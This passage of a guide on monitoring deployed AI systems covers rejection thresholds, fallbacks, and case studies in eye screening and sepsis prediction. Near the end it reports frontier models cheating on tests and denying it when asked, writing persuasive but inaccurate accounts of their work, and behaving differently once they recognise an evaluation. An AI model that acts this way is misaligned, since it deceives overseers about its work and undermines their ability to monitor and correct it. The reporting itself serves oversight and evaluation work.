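| Fog, heaviest | 29.3% | 94.7% | 1.2% |
| Frosted blur, medium | 38.6% | 19.4% | 32.7% |

With the mildest Gaussian noise, the monitor removed every error, but only by rejecting 99.8% of the images, which left about four out of 2,212. The model would have been right on 68% of the rejected images. With medium frosted blur, the monitor rejected barely more images than it did when they were undamaged, although the model's error rate had nearly doubled. Frosted blur apparently changes brightness, saturation, entropy and edges too little for this monitor to detect.

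The rejection rate was therefore a poor guide to how much the image damage had worsened the model's performance. Dario and colleagues consider a high rejection rate acceptable for damaged images because they are rare in practice. That is reasonable for fog, which the system's written operating conditions exclude. A high rate is harder to accept for a slightly noisy camera, because an ageing sensor could make the system unavailable on every flight.

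### Ten thousand support requests

Suppose the support company receives 10,000 requests, of which 200 (2%) fall outside the tested envelope. The chatbot is wrong on half of those 200 and on 4% of the other 9,800. A monitor catches 90% of the requests outside the envelope and wrongly rejects 5% of those inside it. These figures are invented, and the 90% catch rate is optimistic.

| | Outside the envelope | Inside the envelope | Total |
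| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Requests | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |
| Errors without the monitor | 100 | 392 | 492 |
| Rejected | 180 | 490 | 670 |
| Accepted | 20 | 9,310 | 9,330 |
| Errors among accepted requests | 10 | 372 | 382 |

Only 180 of the 670 rejected requests, or 27%, were outside the envelope. As with the language identifier, most rejected requests are ordinary, because ordinary requests are much more common.

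The safety gain is 1.1%, the residual hazard 3.8% and the availability cost 5.6%. The error rate among accepted requests falls from 4.9% to 4.1%. About 372 of the 382 remaining errors are on requests inside the envelope, so a better detector of unfamiliar requests would hardly help. A perfect detector would leave 392 errors, slightly more than the current monitor, because it would accept some ordinary requests that the monitor rejects and the chatbot gets wrong.

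If 20% of requests were outside the envelope, the same monitor would cut errors from 1,320 to 404, a reduction of 69% instead of 22%. Before buying or building a monitor, the company should estimate what share of its requests fall outside the envelope by having staff label a random sample of a few hundred.

### Choosing a threshold by cost

If the company knows what errors and rejections cost, it can work out when to reject. Answering a request that has a probability p of error costs an average of p × C_error, and sending it to a member of staff costs C_reject. Rejection is cheaper when

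p > C_reject / C_error

With the costs used for the length cap, $5 for a rejection and $50 for a wrong answer, the company should reject requests with more than a 10% chance of error. This assumes that staff make no mistakes. If they are wrong 3% of the time, the threshold rises to 13%.

In the example, the chatbot would have been wrong on about 110 of the 670 rejected requests, or 16%. Rejecting them prevents about $5,480 in errors for $3,350 in staff time, so the monitor seems worth having. But some of the rejections may cost more than they save. Suppose the 270 requests with the worst scores include 160 from outside the envelope, and the other 400 include only 20. The chatbot would be wrong on 31% of the first group and 6% of the second. The company should loosen the threshold and let the chatbot answer the 400, which would save $2,000 in staff time and add about $1,260 in errors.

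To make this calculation, the company needs to know the error rate in each range of scores, which requires correct answers to a sample of requests from each range. The company has to keep rejected requests and include some in the sample, because otherwise it can't find out whether its threshold is too strict.

### Thresholds without examples of the threat

It is harder to choose a threshold for inputs that nobody has seen yet. In *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) tested how well this works for image classifiers. They judged 24 monitors by whether each rejected wrong predictions and accepted correct ones. Their set-up closely resembled the one in which Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect OOD detector, and it also used nine threats (new classes, distortions and attacks).

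For each threat, they chose the threshold with four different sets of examples:

- familiar images only
- familiar images and examples of the threat itself
- familiar images and examples of the other eight threats
- familiar images and examples of all nine threats

Developers did best when they knew the threat in advance. When they had examples only of other threats, they did better to leave those out and use familiar images alone. Adding examples of the actual threat to a set that already included the other eight threats made no significant difference, because the others diluted them.

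Dang and colleagues explain this with one case in which the other threats ranged from obvious distortions to nearly invisible attacks. The scores for both correct and wrong predictions varied so widely that the chosen threshold was far too strict by one criterion and far too lenient by another. They suggest that examples from a narrower category, closer to the expected threat, might work better, but they didn't test this.

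These results also cast doubt on published detector scores. In many experiments, researchers measure AUROC, which averages over all thresholds, or tune a detector on the same kind of threat they test it on. An operator has to choose one threshold, usually without examples of the threat, and should expect worse performance.

The choice of threshold also depends on the criterion the developer tries to maximise. A common one is the *F1 score*, which combines precision (the share of rejections that are errors) with recall (the share of errors that the monitor rejects). Dang and colleagues first tried F1, and in 116 of 864 experiments the resulting threshold rejected every test image.

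Choosing the threshold with the highest F1 score can produce a useless monitor that rejects every input. Suppose a tuning set has 800 wrong predictions and 200 correct ones. A sensible threshold rejects 600 of the wrong predictions and 20 of the correct ones, for a precision of 97%, a recall of 75% and an F1 score of 0.85. Rejecting everything gives a precision of 80%, a recall of 100% and a higher F1 score of 0.89.

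The *g-mean* avoids this problem:

g-mean = √(recall × specificity)

The g-mean is the geometric mean of sensitivity, the share of errors that the monitor rejects, and specificity, the share of correct predictions that it accepts. The sensible threshold has a g-mean of 0.82, while the one that rejects everything has a g-mean of 0. Dang and colleagues recommend the g-mean when no examples of the threat are available. Another remedy was to balance the tuning set before applying F1, which produced stricter monitors that caught more errors but also rejected more correct predictions. The usual rule in research, to accept 95% of correct predictions, did worse than the g-mean on balanced measures but wrongly rejected fewer images.

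The g-mean doesn't include costs, though, and it can mislead a company whose model is usually right. In the support example, the g-mean is 0.46 for the threshold that rejects 670 requests and 0.41 for the one that rejects 270, so a company going by the g-mean would choose the stricter threshold. By the company's own costs, the looser one is worth about $740 more. A company that can put even rough prices on errors and rejections should use those prices to choose its threshold instead.

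### What to do with a rejected request

Under the three measures, an error counts as prevented once the monitor rejects the input, but in practice whether the error is prevented depends on the fallback. The options below are for handling the 670 rejected requests, and their assumptions are again invented.

| Fallback | Assumption | Wrong answers that customers rely on | Customers with no answer they can use |
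| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (the chatbot answers) | | 110 | 0 |
| Refuse with a reason, or ask for better input | 40% of customers fix the request, and 4% of the new answers are wrong | 11 | 402 |
| Send to staff | Staff are wrong 2% of the time | 13 | 0 |
| Answer with a warning | One customer in three heeds it and disregards the answer | 73 | 223 |

**Refusing with a reason** takes almost no work, and it works well when the customer can fix the problem. "Your document has 60,000 words, and the limit is 7,500" is a useful message, whereas a detector's score is not. The message also needs to suggest a safe next step, or the customer may split the document to fit the limit.

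**Asking for a better input** suits photographs, because software can often detect blur or poor light and report it to the user. But each new attempt gives the monitor another chance to make a mistake. If it wrongly accepts 10% of unreadable photographs, and a customer sends three unreadable photographs of the same page, the chance that it accepts at least one is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%, assuming independent mistakes. The company should allow one or two retries and then pass the request to a person.

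**Sending the request to another model** can work if someone has tested that model on this kind of input. If the first model rejects long contracts, for example, a slower model with good results on them is a sensible second stage. A larger model may do no better, and without tests the company won't know whether it handles these inputs reliably.

**Sending rejected inputs to a person** is usually the safest choice, but the company needs enough people to review them. At ten minutes each, 670 requests take about 112 hours. Small differences between monitors can change this workload a lot. England's eye-screening programme offers a comparison, although its software passes on suspected disease rather than unfamiliar inputs. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* describes a test of eight commercial systems on about 200,000 screening visits. The best system would have removed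 77% of visits from the human graders' queue, and the worst 26%.

**Answering with a warning** keeps the system available, but most warnings will be unnecessary. In the example, about 84% of the answers with a warning would be correct, so customers who check a few and find nothing wrong will probably stop checking. Warnings also don't help when another program uses the output. They suit questions where a wrong answer would do little harm and customers can easily check the answer.

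**Truncating the input silently** is the worst option. Some software cuts off whatever exceeds the limit and lets the model answer from the rest. The customer gets a fluent answer about a contract whose second half the model never processed, and the log records an ordinary request of permitted length. Arjmandi's tests showed that the missing part often contains the answer. Software that has to shorten a document should at least tell the customer which pages it left out.

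When stopping is itself risky, as it is for a car or for an agent halfway through a task, designers have to test the fallback as part of the system.

### Rejected eye scans in Thailand

*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes Google's test of an eye-screening system that nurses used in 11 clinics in Thailand. The system rejected a large share of its inputs. It looked for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness if doctors don't catch it early. Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only 200 retinal specialists.

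Google had trained its medical AI model on high-quality scans and designed the system to reject images below a quality threshold. Nurses at the clinics photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020), the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. The clinics told patients whose images were rejected to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. Nurses were frustrated, especially when they saw no sign of disease in a rejected image, and some spent time trying to retake or edit the images.

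For some patients, this fallback was probably worse than the process it replaced. Beede and colleagues report that before the trial, nurses typically emailed an ophthalmologist batches of images that looked normal, and usually heard back within one to two weeks. That was slow, but patients had to travel only if the ophthalmologist saw a reason, whereas under the new system a blurred photograph was enough to require the trip. Most Thai patients with diabetes live 100 km or more from the provincial hospitals where ophthalmologists typically work, according to *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*.

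Google then changed how rejected images were handled, which required no retraining or new threshold. Beede (2020) writes in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* that specialists began to review these images alongside the patient's medical records, instead of the system automatically referring every patient whose image it rejected. This spared some patients unnecessary travel, missed work and anxiety, though Beede doesn't say how many.

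The threshold may also have been too strict, but the published accounts don't settle this. To find out how many of the rejected images the model could have read correctly, Google would have had to run the model on them and compare its readings with a specialist's. Later results suggest that unnecessary rejections deprived patients of accurate screening. In *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022) followed 7,651 patients at nine Thai clinics. The system detected 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 84.8% for the specialists who checked every image as a safeguard. Between 8% and 39% of images in that study still failed the quality check, according to Retinal Physician, and it is unknown whether the system would have done as well on them.

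A referral protects a patient only if the patient goes. In *Barriers and Determinants of Referral Adherence in AI-Enabled Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*, Chauhan, Goyal and colleagues (2025) followed 390 older people in Punjab, India, after AI screening. The clinics referred 159 of them to a hospital because the software either found disease or could not read the image. Only 23 (14.5%) went. The COVID-19 pandemic probably lowered attendance, but people also mentioned cost, transport and not knowing much about the disease.

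In a trial in Rwanda, patients were somewhat more likely to attend their referral when they got an AI-supported result immediately (51.5%) than when they waited for a human grader (39.6%), according to *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases*. A system that rejects a patient's image can't provide that immediate result.

Patients with unreadable images are also more likely than most to need a doctor. About half have significant eye disease, according to *Diabetic Retinopathy Assessment Variability Among Eye Care Providers*. A cataract, for example, can both blur the photograph and need treatment. If only 14.5% of such patients attended their referral, about 7 of every 50 with disease would reach a specialist. This estimate is rough because it combines figures from very different places, but it shows how little rejecting an image can achieve when few patients attend their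 referral.

Accepting nearly every image also causes problems. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* describes a system in Moga, also in Punjab, that classified 682 of 686 eyes as readable. Human graders found 50 unreadable, but the software had passed 46 of those, including all 21 with cataracts. Human readers also disagree about which images to reject. In the study of assessment variability, their rejection rates ranged from 3% to 27%.

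Better photographs reduce both problems. MDedge reports on a study in which 42.5% of retinal photographs from primary care were unreadable, compared with 14.5% from specialty clinics. The specialty clinics used a trained photographer, while medical assistants took the pictures in primary care. The two groups of patients may also have differed, but training staff to take better pictures is an obvious thing to try before loosening a threshold. The support company can show its customers how to photograph a contract before they upload it.

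## Finding failures that pass every input check

Most of the wrong answers that the support company's monitor missed were responses to ordinary requests inside the tested envelope. Even the perfect OOD detector that Guérin and colleagues simulated missed errors of this kind. If such an answer also looks plausible, it is a silent failure, and the company may not learn of it until a complaint arrives months later, if at all.

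Whether a failure is silent depends on what the operator measures. Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, expresses this with a set of deployed measures, each with a normal range. For a failing system in state s,

δ(s) = 1 if at least one measure is outside its normal range, and 0 otherwise

The failure is silent if δ(s) = 0. Bajaj calls a silent failure *incidental* if a measure that would reveal it exists but nobody has installed it, and *structural* if none of the available signals could reveal it. Air Canada's chatbot, for example, told a passenger that he could apply for a bereavement fare after his trip. The airline's policy did not allow this, and a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable. The question was ordinary and the answer sounded like a real policy. By Bajaj's definition the failure was probably incidental, because the airline could have compared the answer with its own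 rules.

Bajaj classed 19 of 36 publicly documented incidents as silent. That share is a poor estimate of how common silent failures are, because the sample is small, one person collected it from sources such as court records, and it can't include failures that nobody noticed. Bajaj also counts the UK Post Office's Horizon system as AI, although it was conventional accounting software.

### Epic's sepsis model

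Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells software for patient records, released a model that estimates each hospital patient's risk of sepsis and updates the estimate every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the scores with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, or 7%. The model raised alerts in 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases, while alerts for a random 18% of stays would have missed about 82%. By these figures, about 12% of the stays with an alert involved sepsis. The model's AUROC was 0.63, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

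The patients were ordinary adult inpatients and the data came from routine hospital records, so limits on the form of the input would have rejected little. Staff could see the false alerts but not the missed cases, which produced no alert. The model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis (7%) who had not received antibiotics in time, the group that an alert could have helped most. This was an observational study at one institution, so it can't show whether the model harmed anyone.

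Later studies elsewhere found similar accuracy. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pools three studies with a total cohort of 922,754 and gives an AUROC of 0.65. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites.

In 2022, Epic released a second version that hospitals can adjust to their own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it at four US health systems on 227,091 hospital visits and stays. Its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version, and it did better at every site. All four systems had adjusted the model beforehand, so the study doesn't show how well it works without adjustment.

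The new version still raises many false alerts. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The score needed to reach that 60% ranged from 14 to 37 across sites, so a hospital that copied another site's threshold could miss many more patients than it expected. Wong, Currey and colleagues advise each hospital to validate the model locally. In August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 organisations were still using the old one.

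Epic also recommends that hospitals using the new version ignore scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, because those scores vary too much. This input limit is reasonable, but between 10% and 30% of the patients with sepsis at the four sites met the criteria for sepsis within that hour and had no blood count, so the model gave them no usable warning.

### A changed mix of familiar inputs

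Like the runway finder in a hazy season, a chatbot can get worse when familiar inputs merely become more or less common. Suppose it is wrong on 1% of easy requests and 41% of hard ones. If 90% of requests are easy, its overall error rate is

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 41% = 5%

If half of them are easy, it is

0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 41% = 21%

This is a form of covariate shift, but every request is of a kind the company has tested, and nothing lies outside the envelope.

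A simple bound limits the damage. Let p_k be the share of requests of kind k in the tests, q_k their share in use, and e_k the error rate for that kind. If no kind becomes more than B times as common, so that q_k ≤ B × p_k for every k, then

Σ q_k e_k ≤ B × Σ p_k e_k

The error rate can therefore grow by at most a factor of B. In the example, hard requests grew from 10% to 50% of the total, so B is 5 and the error rate can't exceed 25%. The actual rate is lower because easy requests became less common, whereas the bound is calculated as if every kind of request had become five times as common.

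To use the bound, the company needs its overall test error rate and a count of each kind of request, but not a separate error rate for each kind. If the error rate in tests was 4.2% and no kind's share of requests has more than doubled, the rate is now at most 8.4%. The bound assumes that the tests covered every kind and that the error rate within each kind hasn't changed. Broad categories can break the second assumption. Refund questions might stay at 10% of all requests while the hard ones among them grow from a tenth to a half. The category's error rate would then rise from 5% to 21% with no change in its share of requests.

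COVID-19 changed the mix of patients in hospitals within weeks. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted alerts from Epic's first sepsis model. Three weeks before the hospitals' first COVID-19 cases, 9% of patients triggered an alert each day, and three weeks after, 21% did. Part of the rise came from cancelling planned operations, which removed many healthier patients. But even if none of those missing patients would have triggered an alert, their absence would have raised the share to only 14%. The number of alerts also rose by 43%, although there were 35% fewer patients.

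Wong, Cao and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so the extra alerts may have been correct. The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020 after nurses reported that there were too many. If the new patients had instead made the model miss more cases, there would have been no extra alerts for the nurses to report.

### A changed right answer

Concept shift changes the correct answers while the inputs stay the same. Suppose 5% of the support company's requests are about how long customers have to return a product, and the chatbot gets 99% of these right. When the company shortens the period from 30 days to 14, all of those answers become wrong, and the overall error rate rises by almost 5 percentage points. The mix of requests hasn't changed, so B is 1, but the bound no longer holds because the error rate for one kind of request has gone from 1% to 100%.

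Two organisations can also disagree about the right answer from the start. *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a news release from the University of Michigan's health policy institute (IHPI), quotes one of the 2021 study's researchers as saying that Epic's own analysis wasn't wrong. Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, while the researchers wanted a definition that mattered to patients and hospitals. The correct label for the same patient record could therefore differ between the two definitions, and a model that did well under one could do badly under the other.

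The support company could make a similar mistake if it counted a request as resolved whenever the customer stopped writing. Customers also stop writing when they give up, so the company's accuracy figure could improve as the chatbot got worse.

### Valid values with the wrong meaning

A nurse weighs a patient at 150 pounds (68 kg) and types 150 into a field for kilograms. If a program sets a drug dose at 10 mg per kilogram, it recommends 1,500 mg instead of 680 mg. A check that accepts weights between 30 and 250 kg won't catch the error.

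Adding the patient's height to the check helps only in some cases. For someone 1.70 m tall, a weight of 150 kg gives a body mass index of 52, which is rare, but a rule that rejected it would also reject the patients who really weigh that much. If a 60-pound child is recorded as weighing 60 kg, the value is normal for an adult, so only the child's age or height could reveal the mistake.

Comparing the value with the patient's last recorded weight would catch most of these errors, because few people more than double their weight between visits. New patients have no earlier record, so it is safer for the scale to send both the number and the unit to the software. The support company has the same problem with a fee of 1,200. A schema can confirm that the field contains a number, but the fee could be monthly or annual.

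### Weak subgroups and shortcuts

An average error rate can hide a group for which the model works badly. If business customers send 5% of the support company's requests and get wrong answers 30% of the time, while everyone else gets them 3% of the time, the overall error rate is about 4.4%, which would meet a target of 5%.

In the 2026 sepsis study, the weakest results came from the two sites made up only of large specialist hospitals, which treat more complicated patients. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports a related result for the first version across nine hospitals, and concludes that such models may be most useful at hospitals with less severely ill patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues also compared patients by age, sex, race and ethnicity, and found that accuracy followed the rate of sepsis in each group, with no other major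 differences. A hospital that checked only these groups could easily have missed how much the results depended on the type of hospital.

Counting results by patient or visit instead of by prediction can also hide a model's weakness. Wong, Currey and colleagues found that the second version's AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92 when they counted each hospital visit once, but between 0.72 and 0.83 when they counted every prediction during the visit separately. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, many researchers count by patient, for example by using each patient's highest score, so a single high score at any time before sepsis counts as a success. For a doctor looking at the current score, the model's performance is closer to the lower figures.

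A *shortcut* is a pattern that produces right answers in testing for a reason that doesn't hold in use. Epic's first model used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so an order is good evidence of sepsis, but the doctor learns nothing new from an alert based on it. Wong, Currey and colleagues give this as one possible reason for the model's poor results.

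They checked whether the second version had the same weakness by counting only scores from before staff had ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. The AUROC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. An ordinary test would not have shown this because, as Valentin and colleagues point out, test data alone can't readily distinguish a model that has learned a general rule from one that relies on a coincidence.

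The support company can look for shortcuts by changing the fact that should determine the answer. If most of its contracts require 8 weeks' notice, a chatbot that always replied "8 weeks" would score well. The company could edit some test contracts to require 5 weeks and see whether the answers change.

### Fluent but wrong text

Clear, confident writing is weak evidence that a language model's answer is correct, though readers often take such writing as a sign that the writer knows the subject. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) tested the small language model that Apple lets app developers run on customers' devices. They asked it 110 questions with a false premise, such as questions about things that don't exist. The model confidently made up an answer to 69% of them. Three other small models did so 7% to 26% of the time.

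Pandey and colleagues then looked for warning signs that a user could see. They recorded 15 visible features of about 3,000 confident answers from the model, including length, readability, hedging and stated confidence. A classifier that used all 15 to separate right answers from wrong ones had an AUROC of 0.55, barely better than guessing.

The Apple model has only about 3 billion parameters, so these rates are weak evidence about the best current models. But in the MGAL tests, larger models from 2025 also wrote fluent text with factual errors.

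A more recent case involves Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest public models in November 2026. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a review of runs that an automatic grader had marked as cheating. The model's explanations were so convincing that the grader at first seemed to be wrong. But the numbers in the explanations differed slightly from those in the code. The differences mattered, and someone who read only the explanations would have approved the work.

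### Wrong goals on ordinary inputs

Training can also give a model the wrong goal, which it then pursues competently. If a company trained its support chatbot to earn high customer ratings, the bot might learn to promise refunds that the policy doesn't allow. Its replies would be polite, and input checks would find nothing wrong because the customers' requests would be ordinary. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports related behaviour in advanced models: all five models the UK AI Security Institute tested for cheating on cybersecurity tasks did so, and most would not admit it when asked.

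These failures are harder to find if the model recognises the test. The institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes how several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese press report on that work, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs in one test whether it was being evaluated. Limits on length, language and format don't prevent a model from recognising a test, because the content of a request can reveal that it is one.

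Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better in it. In a quick and tentative experiment, peralice added a line saying that the environment measured the behaviour of agents, and the share of runs in which Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut fell from 34% to 7%. For Fable 5.1 it barely changed, from 57% to 53%. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar real situations, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but correct and incorrect descriptions of the test's purpose moved its score a good deal, in opposite directions. An operator therefore can't assume that tests consistently make a model look better or worse than it is in real use, and has good reason to review real conversations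 as well.

For most support chatbots, outdated answers and poor performance on some subgroups are probably more common problems than wrong goals. Attackers can exploit any of these weaknesses, because a hostile input can meet every restriction on the form of inputs.

### Auditing a labelled sample

The methods for finding silent failures differ in which causes they can detect.

| Cause | Counting kinds of request | Known-answer probes | Comparing two models | Labelled audit |
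| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Changed mix | Yes | No | Sometimes | Yes |
| Changed right answer | No | If someone updates the answers | Rarely | If reviewers know the new answer |
| Wrong unit | No | No | Rarely | If reviewers check the original source |
| Weak subgroup | No | If the probes cover it | Sometimes | If the sample includes enough of it |
| Fluent but wrong text | No | For the questions asked | Often | Yes |

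In a labelled audit, the company draws a random sample of real requests and has people work out the right answers. If the model's true error rate is p, the probability of finding no errors in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 1% and n = 300, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so a company that finds no errors in 300 cases can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%.

That assumes the reviewers notice every error, which is unlikely with fluent text. The company can measure how many they miss by adding answers it knows to be wrong. If reviewers find 16 of 20 planted errors, they catch roughly 80%, and an audit of 300 answers that finds no other errors puts the true error rate below about 1.25% instead. Reviewers should also work out the answer from the contract before they read the chatbot's version, because a plausible reply may sway them.

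Regular audits can reveal a rise in the error rate. Suppose the chatbot's usual error rate is 4%, so a weekly sample of 300 contains about 12 errors. The company could investigate whenever it finds 20 or more. If the error rate hadn't changed, this would happen in about 2% of weeks. If the rate doubled to 8%, a single week's audit would reveal it more than 80% of the time. A problem that starts just after a sample is drawn can still affect customers for a week before the next audit.

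A random sample of 300 requests gives little information about small groups. Business customers send 5% of requests, so the sample would include only about 15 of theirs. Even if the model answered all 15 correctly, its error rate for that group could still plausibly be as high as 18%. The company should draw extra cases from groups it cares about, report each group separately, and weight the groups by their actual share of requests when it calculates the overall error rate.

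Checking many groups produces false alarms. If the company tests 20 independent groups and each has a 5% chance of looking unusual by luck, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The company should confirm a surprising result on a fresh sample before acting on it.

### Known-answer probes and planted faults

A *known-answer probe* is a question that the company already knows the answer to and sends through the live system at regular intervals. A few hundred probes can run every hour, so they catch some failures much sooner than an audit does. If an update damages the chat template or a program stops passing attachments to the model, the probes will start failing almost at once.

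Probes can't reveal a change in the mix of inputs users send, because the company chooses the probes. They can also hide a change in the correct answer. If the probe file still lists the refund period as 30 days after the policy changes to 14, the chatbot passes by giving the wrong answer. Whoever changes a policy should therefore have to update the probes that depend on it.

Engineers can also test a checker by planting faults. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) describes such a test on AI agents that extract values from technical datasheets. In 50 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the experimenters withheld either the tools for navigating the document or the tools for cross-checking a value, then inserted an answer that would pass the usual check. Scoring the output alone flagged none of the runs, while a detector that checked which tools the agent had used flagged all 50.

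The perfect score was easier to get because the planted faults removed exactly the tools the detector looked for. The detector would have passed an agent that used all its tools on the wrong document. To catch that, the experimenters also searched the intended datasheet for the quotation the agent had stored as evidence. In 11 runs with a decoy document, none of the stored quotations appeared in the intended datasheet, so this check flagged all 11. An exact search would also flag a correct answer if the agent had paraphrased the quotation. The support company could use the same check to catch a notice period quoted from another customer's contract.

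### Disagreement between models

If two models give different answers to a question with one right answer, at least one of them is wrong. When they disagree on a share D of inputs, their error rates therefore satisfy

e₁ + e₂ ≥ D

If the chatbot and a second model disagree on 10% of requests, at least one of them has an error rate of 5% or more. Agreement doesn't put an upper limit on their error rates, because both models can be wrong in the same way. For example, two models trained before the refund policy changed would both give the old figure of 30 days. Valentin and colleagues note that an image can lie well inside the permitted operating conditions and cause no disagreement between models, even though the model has failed to find the features it needs.

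Disagreement between models is more useful for deciding which requests people should review. Suppose 1,000 requests include 40 errors, and the 100 on which the models disagree include 25 of them. Reviewing those 100 would find 25 errors, compared with about four in a random 100. The company would still need to review a random sample of the other 900, because 15 errors remain there and the disagreements alone would put the error rate at 25% instead of 4%.

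A company with only one model can ask it the same question several times. Pandey and colleagues did this with the Apple model and withheld the answer when the repeated answers differed. In their test, confident made-up answers fell from 75% to 3%, and accuracy on the answers the system still gave rose from 43% to 83%. The method multiplies the computation needed and withholds some correct answers. It also misses errors that the model repeats. If a bad scan makes an 8 look like a 3, the model may well give the same wrong answer every time.

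### Estimating accuracy without labels

Labelling is slow, so operators also estimate accuracy from data they already have. Guérin and colleagues note that a single image is hard to classify as in- or out-of-distribution, but a batch of images can count as out-of-distribution if the model's accuracy on it falls below a chosen limit. This definition suits monitoring over time, but it requires an estimate of the model's accuracy on each batch.

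**Reweighting** estimates the overall error rate from the old error rate for each kind of request and the new mix of requests. If the company knows that its chatbot is wrong on 1% of easy requests and 41% of hard ones, it only needs to count how many of each kind came in this week. If half were hard, the estimated overall rate is 21%. The estimate is right as long as the error rate within each kind stays the same.

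**Average confidence** estimates a model's accuracy as the average probability it assigns to its answers. This works only if the model is *calibrated* on current inputs, meaning that answers given a probability of 95% are right 95% of the time. The Apple model's stated confidence on factual questions averaged 98.8%, but 68% of its answers were both confident and wrong, so at most 32% were right.

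**Thresholded confidence** needs a weaker assumption. On a labelled sample with 5% errors, the company finds the confidence level below which 5% of the answers fall. If 21% of this week's answers fall below that level, it estimates an error rate of 21%. The share of answers below the level has to keep matching the share of errors, but the confidence values don't have to be accurate probabilities. The assumption fails if confident errors become more common. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) describes the same weakness in image classifiers that accept confident predictions automatically, and reports that adding a score for how typical an image is of its predicted class improves the ranking of errors.

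None of these estimates can detect when the right answer to a request has changed. Two companies could receive the same requests and run the same chatbot, but one allows returns for 30 days and the other for 14. Any method that uses only the requests and the chatbot's outputs must give both companies the same estimate, even though the chatbot is right about the refund period at one and wrong at the other. If estimated accuracy drops suddenly, the support company can bring its next audit forward, but a steady estimate doesn't justify skipping an audit.
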